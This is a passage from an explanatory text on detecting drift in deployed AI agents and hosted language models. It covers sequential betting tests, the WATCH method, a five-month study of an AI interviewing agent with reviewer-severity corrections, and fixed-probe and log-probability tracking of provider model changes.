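If nothing changes, the expected total after t sessions is t. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 100,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 100,000 sessions on average, but the operator loses the guarantee that there will probably never be one.

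### Testing whether the loss has risen too far

Podkopaev and Ramdas use betting to test for harm directly. Their measure is the risk, meaning the expected loss per case, which for the refund agent can be its failure rate. The operator chooses a tolerance ε and a limit δ on the chance of a false alarm, and then takes three steps:

1. From a labelled reference sample, compute an upper bound U on the original risk. The chance that the true risk lies above U must be at most δ/2.
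2. After each new labelled session, compute a lower bound L on the live risk. The chance that L ever exceeds the true risk must also be at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If the shift is within the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only when at least one bound is wrong, which has probability at most δ. The lower bound can be found by having a gambler bet against each possible failure rate simultaneously. It is the lowest rate against which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 2/δ.

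Suppose the shop sets δ at 5% and tolerates a rise of one percentage point. With 200 failures in 10,000 reference sessions, U is about 2.3%, so L has to exceed 3.3%. If the live rate is 6%, the best bet against 3.3% needs about 400 live sessions. With 10 failures in 500 reference sessions, U is 3.65%, so L has to exceed 4.65%, and the test needs about 1,950 live sessions. The speed of detection therefore depends as much on the quality of the reference estimate as on the flow of new labels.

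The method accepts labels that arrive late or in batches, but the shop should label a random sample of sessions. If it labels only the sessions that customers complain about, the test measures the risk only in those sessions. The loss also has to be bounded, so the shop could use the error in pounds, capped at £500, but not an uncapped surprise score.

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tried the test on simulated points from two overlapping classes. They trained the classifier on data in which class 1 made up 25% of cases. Their formula puts its error rate at about 13% at that share, 9% when the share falls to 10%, and 26% when it rises to 75%. If the error rate is allowed to rise by five percentage points, the shift becomes harmful only when the share passes about 44%. A test that responds to any change would flag a fall to 10%, although the classifier makes fewer errors there. In their simulations,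 the test detected harmful shifts more often and sooner with bounds that adjusted to the variance of the losses than with a simpler bound that ignored it.

Experiments with images showed that people can misjudge which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a small neural network trained to read clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits they had blurred, overlaid with zigzags or moved within the frame. They set the tolerance at ten percentage points and repeated the test 50 times for each kind of image. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest of these changes. Five newly trained networks showed the same weakness. In another experiment, which used a system that gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, fog was consistently harmful only at the highest of three levels.

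The test can also follow gradual drift, but it then applies to the average risk since monitoring began. In one simulation, the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85%, increasing by ten percentage points every 200 cases, and the test consistently detected the harm. Like plain counting, this average reacts slowly after a long good period. The shop can avoid this by starting new tests regularly, but this weakens the guarantee to one on the average run length.

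This method detects only the effect of structural drift on the loss. The vendor's change to types A and B leaves the overall failure rate at 2%, so the test raises no alarm until type B's share of traffic grows. An analyst who looks for the cause near the date of the alarm will find the furniture sales and may overlook the vendor's change.

A rise in loss also does not show whether retraining the same kind of model would be enough to repair the system. In another simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier to separate points near the centre of a circle from points on one arc of its edge. A straight boundary worked well at first but failed when new points appeared all the way round the circle, even though the rule linking position to class had not changed. The test detected the harm after a small number of cases, but no straight boundary could have separated the new data, so retraining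 the same kind of classifier would not have solved the problem.

### WATCH: separating changed inputs from changed outcomes

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) also try to identify the cause of an alarm. Their example is a program that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An increase in young adult patients may be harmless, because the program has seen many of them and their risk is easy to predict. Much older patients may be unlike any the program has seen. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would change the relation between age and risk, even if the patients' ages stayed the same.

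WATCH gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the gap between the predicted and the actual value, and ranks it among the scores of earlier cases. If 4 of 99 earlier cases have a higher score, the new case gets a conformal p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, with the exact value drawn at random. As long as new cases come from the same distribution as old ones, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler can then bet on the next p-value, with the multiplier

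1 + b(p − 0.5),

where b is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. WATCH spreads the gambler's wealth over these three options and shifts it as results come in. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and Ville's inequality applies as before.

An ordinary conformal test would raise an alarm even if only the inputs had changed. WATCH can prevent this by giving earlier cases different weights:

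weight of an earlier case = frequency of such inputs now / frequency of such inputs before.

When damaged-goods claims rise from 20% to 50% of the refund agent's traffic, each earlier damaged-goods claim gets a weight of 2.5 and each plain return a weight of 0.625. The weighted log then has a failure rate of 6%, which matches the new sessions, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the photograph rule is introduced instead, the inputs don't change, so all the weights stay at 1. The new failure rate of 6% is then surprisingly high compared with the log's 3.6%, and the gambler's wealth grows.

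In practice, the frequencies are unknown for inputs such as text or patient records. WATCH therefore trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and derives the weights from its output. It starts doing so when a second betting test, which uses only the inputs, finds enough evidence that they have changed. Prinster and colleagues read the two tests together:

| Test on inputs alone | Main test, with weights | Suggested cause |
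|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

The table can suggest a cause but can't prove it. If the winter sale and the photograph rule began in the same week, both tests would respond, and the operator might blame the sale alone. If the inputs changed too little for the second test to detect, a covariate shift could look like a concept shift. The classifier that supplies the weights can also cause errors. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, WATCH raised an alarm when it used a simple linear classifier but adapted without raising an alarm when it used a neural network on the same data.

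WATCH also uses a different standard of harm from the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. WATCH treats a shift as benign if the system's prediction intervals, after reweighting, still contain the true value as often as they should. The growth in damaged-goods claims meets this standard, because the failure rate for each type of request is the same as before. But the shop's overall failure rate has risen from 3.6% to 6%, which may be more than it can accept. An operator who cares about the total number of wrong refunds should also test the overall loss.

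On real data, adaptation prevented needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues used a US survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The prediction intervals still contained at least the intended 90% of true values. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary conformal test raised an alarm and WATCH did not. In an experiment with five runs, they brightened some photographs shown to an image classifier. The ordinary test quickly raised an alarm at the mildest level, while WATCH raised one only at the most severe level, when 70% of the images were altered.

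They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a concept shift in three datasets. In the first two rows of results, the methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two rows are for versions that keep starting new bets and have an average run length of 20,000.

| Method | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
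| Podkopaev and Ramdas | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| WATCH, with new bets | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, with new bets | 111 | 154 | 193 |

WATCH detected shifts more than three times as fast as the rival test under the stricter guarantee. With new bets, its lead was much smaller, and the two methods were equally fast on the bicycle rental data. The comparison also favours WATCH because its scores reflect the size of each error, whereas the rival test recorded only whether the interval missed the true value. The weights did not contribute to the detection speed, since an unweighted conformal test was equally fast. However, WATCH clearly needs less computing time. On the superconductor data, its version with new bets ran in about 0.9 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for the rival version.

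These results seem to contradict Podkopaev and Ramdas, who found that ordinary conformal tests often missed harmful shifts. In their simulations, the shift was present from the start or arrived after only 100 normal cases, so the test had few or no normal cases for comparison. They also warned that such a test can lose evidence over time as the shifted data become the "new normal". Prinster and colleagues gave their test a large labelled reference set from before the change, which probably explains much of the difference. Operators should also give their tests such a reference set.

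Early versions of the WATCH paper wrongly claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any kind of data. The latest version gives a counterexample with three observations, in which a gambler could expect to gain 8.3% on a bet although nothing had changed. Prinster and colleagues added the condition that each new case may depend on the earlier ones, but not on their order. They note that their covariate-shift test meets this condition, so their experiments still stand. The practical version of WATCH reuses one fixed reference set, so its guarantee assumes that the set is large enough to represent the original scores accurately.

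For the refund agent, a more immediate problem with WATCH is that its p-values carry little information. The natural score is the difference between the refund paid and the refund due, which is zero in about 98% of sessions, and WATCH breaks these ties at random. After the failure rate jumps from 2% to 6%, even the best constant bet of the form above would need about 2,000 sessions to reach a wealth of 100, compared with 170 for the direct bet on failures. WATCH is better suited to systems whose errors vary in size from case to case.

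Whether WATCH flags structural drift depends on the score. The repeated-lookup fault leaves the share of wrong payments at 2%, so a score based only on payment error would miss it. A score that compares each session with the full chain of states could reveal the fault, because sessions with both a repeated lookup and a wrong payment would become more common than the chain predicts. WATCH would then detect the structural change before it affected the total loss. But a change in one of the chain's probabilities could raise the same alarm, so "concept shift" in the table does not mean the model needs a new structure.

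Both methods rely on labels. Prinster and colleagues mention a later extension of the Podkopaev-Ramdas test that estimates missing labels, but those estimates would still be subject to the limit on unlabelled data. For example, a program that had learned to judge refunds under the old photograph rule would keep approving answers that are wrong under the new one.

### Learning what to look for

The methods above require the operator to choose a loss or a score in advance. Zhou and colleagues argue that this suits text poorly, because text can change in too many ways to anticipate. A narrow measure, such as the politeness of replies, may miss every other kind of change, while a broader one, such as the overall distance from typical replies, covers more kinds but responds weakly to each.

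Their method, monitoring-by-betting, lets the gambler choose a new measure before each session, using everything seen so far. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to keep its replies short, and it often stops asking when the parcel arrived. The gambler notices the pattern and bets that it will continue. Her measure f is 1 for a session without the question and 0 otherwise, and her multiplier is

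1 + 0.5 × (f for the new session − average f in a reference sample).

If 20% of the reference sessions lack the question, a new session without it multiplies her wealth by 1.4, and one with it by 0.9. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1. If the share of sessions without the question has risen to 60%, she needs about 70 sessions to multiply her wealth by 100,000. She may change f at any time, provided she chooses it before seeing the next session and without using the reference sample.

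A program places the bets. It turns each text into a list of features, estimates when a change might have happened, and trains a classifier to separate the texts before that point from those after it. It then uses the classifier's output as f. One version uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Another has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the texts and looks for a few whose answers have changed. The program controls the average run length by adding up bets from every possible starting point.

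Strictly, it does so only as the reference sample becomes very large. Zhou and colleagues found in simulations that 30 reference cases were enough, but this would be risky for rare failures. If the refund agent fails 2% of the time, a random sample of 30 sessions contains no failures more than half the time. With such a sample, a gambler who bets on failures would lose nothing on successes and gain 50% on each failure. She would multiply her starting money by 100,000 within about 1,400 sessions, even if the agent had not changed.

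In the first text experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The version with yes-or-no questions detected the rise fastest among the methods that had to learn what had changed. It soon began using the question of whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere, and it was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor given the true difference between the two sets of embeddings. A fixed monitor that compared reviews with sample texts about ambience was slow, even though its designers knew what would change. A correct description of a topic may not match how the topic appears in the embeddings.

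The second experiment used data closer to a live log. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI tool drafts clinical notes, which doctors then edit. Zhou and colleagues took rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known update of the tool's model. All the learning monitors detected the update considerably faster than the fixed ones. This time the version with embeddings, alone or combined with the question-based version, did best, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions still helped explain the change by showing that doctors less often had to reorganise a note or delete unnecessary material.

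The update had therefore improved the drafts in these respects, and many of the rheumatologists agreed. The monitor still raised an alarm because it tests for any change, harmful or not. The winter sale would also trigger it. An operator who wants alerts only for harmful shifts also needs to test the loss, and can use the learned questions to investigate.

Monitoring-by-betting can flag structural drift before it measurably affects the loss, as long as the drift is visible in the text. Double refunds would be visible if the log includes tool calls, and the program might learn to test whether the agent paid twice. The photograph rule would not be detectable without labels. For the repeated-lookup fault, the shop would have to add the result of each check to the text, because the number of repeated lookups does not change and only their connection with wrong payments is new.

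A learned question can also suggest which variable the reliability model lacks. If the question is "Did a wrong payment follow a second lookup?", the analyst needs to split the payment state. Zhou and colleagues caution that the language model may find something that only correlates with the real cause. If the lookup tool fails mostly in the evening, the learned question might be about the time of day instead, and an analyst who split the chain by hour would still have the wrong structure.

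## One production agent followed for five months

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and benchmarks. For their October 2026 working paper, Zhang and Esposito instead followed a deployed agent from March to August of that year. The agent interviews job applicants by voice and video. The two economists had human reviewers' scores for 2,611 recorded interviews, the agent's change log, and daily counts of support tickets.

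Esposito has a professional interest in the subject, as chief economist at micro1, a Silicon Valley AI company. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that demand for human evaluation will persist even as models improve. Ansari is micro1's chief executive, and Zhang, of Harvard University, is another co-author. *The AI Scaling Bottleneck* (Kaur, 2026) advertises micro1's managed evaluation service and recommends continuous monitoring for drift. The data on the interviewing agent include payroll figures and job postings for annotation work, so its operator may well be micro1. These ties are a reason for caution about the five-month study's conclusion that firms need regular evaluation, although the study also reports several results that weaken that conclusion.

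### How much of a score comes from the reviewer

Reviewers watched each recording and filled in a checklist with nine categories, such as audio quality, conversation structure and latency (how long the agent takes to respond). The score for a category is the share of its items that the interview passed. The stability index is the average of the nine scores. The paper reports changes in the index as multiples of the standard deviation of individual recordings' scores. Reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session.

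The recordings fall into 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. Most batches have between 68 and 335 recordings, but the last has only 35 because the data ended before it was complete. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all in the batch of 21 May.

Within the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The reviewer's identity therefore predicted a recording's score much better than the fortnight of the interview did.

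B was stricter than A on some measures but not on others. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for latency but only 0.13 for conversation structure, and the two reviewers largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. They disagreed most when the checklist required a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points, so correcting every measure as if B were generally strict would have made the comparison of critical failures worse.

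### The two-stage estimate

Zhang and Esposito first separate the reviewers from the agent with a regression:

score = state of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + noise.

The regression estimates one number for each batch and a severity for each reviewer, with A's severity fixed at zero. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, changes in the agent over time cannot explain the gap between their scores. The batch numbers estimate the average score A would have given if A had reviewed every recording.

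The second stage smooths these batch numbers with the local-level model described earlier. Here the model also accounts for error in B's estimated severity, which affects every batch that B helped to score.

The correction raises the trend over the whole period from 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.102. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. By 10 August B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The smoothed index rose from 0.05 in late March to 0.58 on 10 August, an increase of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07.

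More recordings would not have revealed the improvement in the raw average. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that when a model judge is systematically biased, more comparisons only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The adjustment assumes that the gap between A and B is the same in every batch, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would usually produce (p = 0.015). *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of raters, warns that assuming constant severity may be unrealistic. The rise does not depend on the correction for B, though, because A's scores alone show a slightly steeper trend, of 0.124 a month.

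Reviewer A may have become more lenient over the five months. If both reviewers relaxed their standards together, comparing their scores would not reveal it, and the agent would seem to improve. An operator could check for this by mixing some recordings from March into the August batch and having the reviewers score them again without knowing the dates.

Language models that act as judges need the same treatment. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that nine language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the rating scale. A judge can also make the same error consistently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that two, both in production use, gave very stable answers on repeated tests but were strongly influenced by the order of the responses. Zhang and Esposito treat each version of a model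 judge as a new reviewer. An operator who upgrades the judge should therefore have the old and new versions score the same sessions before comparing this month's scores with last month's.

### Improvements and failures around the deploys

The rise in the index came from a few categories. The share of interviews that lost at least one point for conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%. That share fell from 28% to 11% for latency, and from 16% to almost zero for synchronisation of sound and picture. Only the improvement in conversation structure remains statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing nine categories. Four categories showed no trend, and most of those had nearly perfect scores throughout.

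The estimated rate of critical failures, the most serious kind, rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August. The index was already rising in April, so an operator who followed it alone would have missed this increase.

The firm released three new versions of the agent during the five months. On 23 April the vendor launched a new model that the agent did not use, which gave Zhang and Esposito a date on which nothing should have changed. The table compares the two batches before each event with the two after it, adjusting for reviewers.

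| Event | Index (standard deviations) | Critical failures (percentage points) | Overall impression (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April, deploy | +0.20 | +4.7 | −0.43 |
| 23 April, vendor's launch | +0.02 | +4.0 | −0.05 |
| 16 July, deploy | 0.00 | −0.8 | −0.09 |
| 29 July, deploy | +0.12 | −0.7 | −0.05 |

The April deploy rewrote a speech component and deleted several hundred lines of the prompt. It may have fixed old faults while adding a new one. The rise in critical failures at the vendor's launch is not a separate effect, because two of the four batches in that comparison are also in the 12 April comparison.

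Four batches are too few for a reliable test. The p-value for April's rise in the index is 0.008 if all recordings count as independent, but 0.29 with allowance for possible shared influences within a batch. The comparisons can suggest which deploys mattered but can't prove that any did.

When a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording overwrote the first. Synchronisation problems accounted for 73% of critical failures, so reviewers may have blamed the agent for some failures that the recording software caused. The defect appears in the change log in August, but without a start date, and how much of the spring peak it explains is unknown.

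A sup-F search places the largest shift in the index between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. The index is 0.34 standard deviations higher afterwards. With only 14 points, the test's usual thresholds do not apply, so Zhang and Esposito use the test only to locate the shift.

The step is harder to interpret because B had joined on 21 May. In the batch of 1 June, B's gap from A was only 0.53, so a fixed correction of 0.79 puts that batch's estimate about 0.13 above A's own average. This probably exaggerates the first reading after the step, but it can't explain the whole step, because the index stayed high in later batches, when B was again as strict as usual or stricter.

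### Drift in steps

The local-level model also estimates how far the agent's state typically moves in a week. Zhang and Esposito fitted it three times, and in the second and third versions they let the state jump by any amount on certain dates without counting the jump as drift.

| Dates at which the index may jump freely | Typical weekly movement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
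| The three deploys | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
| The three deploys and the late-May step | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 |

The estimate hardly changed in the second row, whereas it would have fallen sharply if the deploys had caused most of the movement. Most of the index's measured movement therefore took place between logged deploys. Once the model also allows for the late-May step, the remaining data are consistent with both no drift (p = 0.50) and substantial drift (the upper limit is 0.151 a week).

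The rate of critical failures changed more gradually. Its typical weekly change was 0.93 percentage points in the first version, 0.76 in the second and 0.67 in the third, although the last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Because the local-level model assumes many small steps, it can fit one large jump only by raising its estimate of the typical movement for all weeks. The intervals without a deploy add up to 16 weeks. By a rough calculation, one jump of 0.34 in that time has the same average squared movement as a step of 0.085 every week, which is close to the model's estimate of 0.086. The model therefore treats the agent as changing a little every week, whereas the index seems to have stayed still for long periods and then jumped.

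This affects how long an evaluation remains informative. Zhang and Esposito consider a case in which the firm stops evaluating and deploys nothing. With a weekly movement of 0.086, the standard deviation of the forecast grows to 0.18 after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. It reaches 0.20, the size of the change at the April deploy, after about five weeks, by which time a shift that large could have gone unnoticed. Across the 95% interval for the weekly movement, the time to reach 0.20 ranges from 1 to 21 weeks.

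Even that range understates the uncertainty, because it depends on drift being smooth. If we exclude the late-May step as a single event, the best estimate of weekly movement is zero, and the old evaluation never goes stale. At the upper limit of 0.151, it goes stale in less than two weeks. The five-week estimate therefore depends almost entirely on one unexplained event. The two economists acknowledge that the movement was concentrated in one step and advise against reading the estimate as a smooth forecast.

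If unlogged changes are instead treated as rare jumps, one jump in 16 weeks implies a chance of about 27% of at least one more in the next five weeks. The old evaluation would then most likely be as good after five weeks as on the first day, with a smaller chance of being badly wrong. But a rate estimated from one event is so uncertain that the chance of another jump could be anywhere from under 1% to over 80%. The firm would need a much longer record, with several such jumps, to set an interval between evaluations this way.

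### Possible causes of the late-May step

Zhang and Esposito give three explanations for the movement between deploys and cannot choose among them. Someone may have changed the live agent without recording it in the code repository, for example by editing a prompt or a setting stored elsewhere. The vendor may have updated the model without changing its name. Or the agent may have been interviewing different people. For the late-May step, they add that the April deploy may have taken several batches to show its full effect.

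The mix of candidates changed. Software and engineering roles made up 17% of interviews in March and 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for those posted in August. Software engineers may have better connections or know how to restart a frozen call, which would make an unchanged agent look more reliable.

The recordings have no identifier for the job or the candidate, so nobody can check this directly. With one, an analyst could have compared software interviews in early May with those in June, or reweighted the earlier recordings as WATCH does. The firm's records offer some evidence that a change of candidates is not the whole explanation. The categories that improved over the five months are the ones engineers worked on, and the change log records no work on those that stayed flat. That work helps explain the general trend more than the sudden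 rise in late May, when nothing was deployed to production.

The engineers could still investigate the first explanation by searching the history of settings and prompt tables outside the repository. The firm would have had less to explain if it had kept all configuration under version control and used dated versions of the vendor's model.

### A decline outside the checklist

The firm tested new versions on a separate staging channel before releasing them, and reviewers scored 910 recordings from its pre-release channels. The average overall impression on the staging channel was 8.5 out of 10 in the four weeks before a decline began in mid-May, and 3.9 at the lowest point. The stability index barely moved, from 0.02 to −0.11. Coherence fell from a perfect score to 0.87, and the other eight categories stayed at 0.92 or above.

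These averages cover 116 recordings before the decline and 78 at its lowest point, so a few bad calls cannot account for the difference. One person scored almost all of the recordings, so a change of reviewers cannot account for it either. Impressions of the production agent were flat over the same weeks, which suggests that the reviewer had not become harsher.

Whatever the reviewer disliked was largely outside the checklist. A reliability model built only from the nine categories would have had no variable for this failure, and re-estimating its parameters would not have added one. The decline showed up only in the answer to the open question about overall impression, which could not identify the fault.

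In June, engineers were changing how the agent reconnects after a lost connection. One change introduced a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Another added ten seconds to the start of a session. The dates fit poorly with these changes as causes of the decline, though both are plausible. Impressions began to fall three weeks before the first change, and the worst week came after the engineers had removed the delay. The decline never appeared in production, but no record shows whether the reviewers' scores prompted the engineers to act.

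METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that agents given 18 real tasks from two software projects often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes, because of weak test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Automatic tests of whether the code worked would have missed these problems, much as the interview checklist missed the decline on the staging channel.

### What the support tickets add

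Support tickets are useful here because they do not pass through the reviewers. Between 5 May and 17 September, candidates filed an average of 46 interview-related tickets a day, compared with 312 about other technical issues. The ratio of interview-related tickets to other technical tickets fell by about 10% a month, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. The number of interview-related tickets did not clearly fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled.

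This supports the claim that the agent improved, though less firmly than the headline figure suggests. If the period ends on 31 August instead of 17 September, the decline in tickets per interview shrinks to 4% a month and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Zhang and Esposito also compared the tickets with the reviewers' scores before and after five different dates, and the two agreed in direction every time. But both series moved fairly steadily over the summer, so they would have agreed even if they were unrelated.

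The tickets also give little evidence that the agent improved at the late-May step. Tickets per interview rose in June and July, just after the index jumped, and fell only later. Newer applicants, fewer of whom came through referrals, may have been more likely to complain, which could have hidden an improvement. The ticket record starts on 5 May, more than three weeks after the April deploy, so it cannot show whether candidates noticed the spring rise in critical failures.

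It is unknown whether evaluation improved the agent, since the firm evaluated it throughout and has no comparison group. Of the 27 groups of code changes in the log, 63% came within a week after reviewers had signed off half of a batch, compared with the 67% expected by chance. The programme's reviewers were paid a total of $7,806 a month. By September the firm was receiving an estimated 428 fewer interview-related tickets a month than if their ratio to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If each ticket costs the firm $100, the programme would cover its reviewers' pay if it caused about 18% of that reduction. But the estimate depends heavily on which months are compared, and the average reduction from June to September was much smaller.

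## Fixed test prompts as a check on the model itself

A fixed probe is a test prompt that the operator sends repeatedly to see whether the answers change. Because the prompt stays the same, a lasting change in the answers cannot come from the users. Fixed probes would have helped Zhang and Esposito narrow down the possible causes of the late-May step in their interviewing agent.

The refund shop, for example, could send 50 invented requests to its agent every night. Comparing the agent's answers with the live failure rate gives four cases.

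| | Live results unchanged | Live results changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers unchanged | No sign of a change | Probably a change in the customers, the tools or the correct answers |
| Probe answers changed | Probably a change in the model or its serving, with no visible harm yet | Probably a change in the model or its serving, which may explain the live results |

The winter sale and the photograph rule belong in the upper right cell. The vendor's change to request types A and B left the overall failure rate at 2%. That change belongs in the lower left cell if the shop sends enough type B probes to notice it.

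If the nightly requests pass through the whole agent, a changed answer could come from the shop's own prompt or lookup tool as well as from the vendor's model. To narrow down the source, the shop can send a separate set of probes directly to the model, without the shop's prompt or tools. If both sets of answers change, the vendor is the likely source. If only the agent's answers change, the shop should check its own software first.

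These interpretations are only probable, because two changes can coincide and probes can miss a change. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor has altered the model. Its probes would detect an alteration 30% of the time and give a false alarm 1% of the time. An alarm then raises the probability of an alteration to 97%, but a night without an alarm lowers it only to 41%.

### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

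Answers to the same probe vary even when nobody has changed the system. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, hosted by OpenAI, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, run locally. In 30 runs, that is about seven distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini and three from llama3.1-8b, while a perfectly repeatable model would give one.

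At temperature 0.7, almost every run of either model produced a new answer. Replacing a few words of the prompt with synonyms raised the temperature-zero figures substantially, to 0.57 and 0.27. An operator who edits a probe even slightly should therefore collect a new baseline.

Nicholson measured only wording, and two differently worded replies can lead to the same refund. But answers in a fixed format vary too. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked hosted models to rank a list of candidates, then repeated the same request. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the repeated rankings agreed at 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore present within a single day, and an operator who compared only Monday's answers with Tuesday's would have mistaken it for drift.

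Median agreement at four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to cancel the effect of batch size. The software helped only while the server was quiet, because other traffic raised the disagreement 8.4-fold. Probes sent at 3 a.m. may therefore vary less than customers' requests at noon.

Without a measured baseline, this variation is easy to mistake for drift. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a database function by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suggest a silent change in infrastructure as the cause. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, and they report that some prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. Ordinary variation could explain the failure equally well. To distinguish drift from ordinary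 variation, an operator has to repeat each probe several times a day and check whether answers differ more between days than within a day.

### Log-probability tracking

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it chooses one. A small change to the model can shift these probabilities while the chosen token stays the same, so an operator who compares only the text may miss it. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs, along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a test with four steps:

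1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Do this ten times for the reference sample, and ten times again later.
2. Each reply lists the logprobs of the most probable tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. If a token is missing from one list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's logprob within each sample. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two samples, taken over all tokens.
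4. Pool the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute S again. After many random splits, the p-value is the share of them in which S is at least as large as in the real split.

Suppose only two tokens appear. One has an average logprob of −0.50 before and −0.46 after, and the other has −1.20 before and −1.32 after. S is then (0.04 + 0.12) / 2, or 0.08. Logprobs fluctuate between identical requests, so we use a permutation test, which compares this S with the values from random splits, to judge whether it is large. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which replies came first, so the real split should give an S similar to those from the random splits.

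Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The accuracy column below gives the chance that an altered model receives a higher score than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
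| Algebra quiz | Correct answers to 100 questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 67.0% | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the accuracy of logprob tracking and the quiz overlap widely, so logprob tracking's overall lead is uncertain. Its clear advantages are lower cost and sensitivity to very small changes. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights after one training example. It also detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the quiz could detect a change only when about one in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were.

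All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and flagged a change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

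The causes remain unexplained. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers had no confirmed list of changes to check against, so the true number could be higher or lower than 37. The strict threshold ignores small shifts, and comparing adjacent days misses slow drift. Some flagged shifts may also be trivial. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

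The method also needs the provider to return logprobs. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. A provider could also recognise the lone "x" prompt and keep answering it with the old model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

### Probes that need only the answer

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove the need for logprobs. They search for one-token prompts for which two replies are almost exactly equally likely, so that both appear even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights then makes one reply appear every time. To find such prompts, they send many candidates three times each and keep those that receive different replies.

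If a prompt has two equally likely replies, the chance that an unchanged model gives the same reply three times in a row is one in four. With five such prompts, the chance of this happening on all five is about one in 1,000.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has a documented cause. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model on 29 January. An operator who knew only the model name in its own requests could have missed the replacement.

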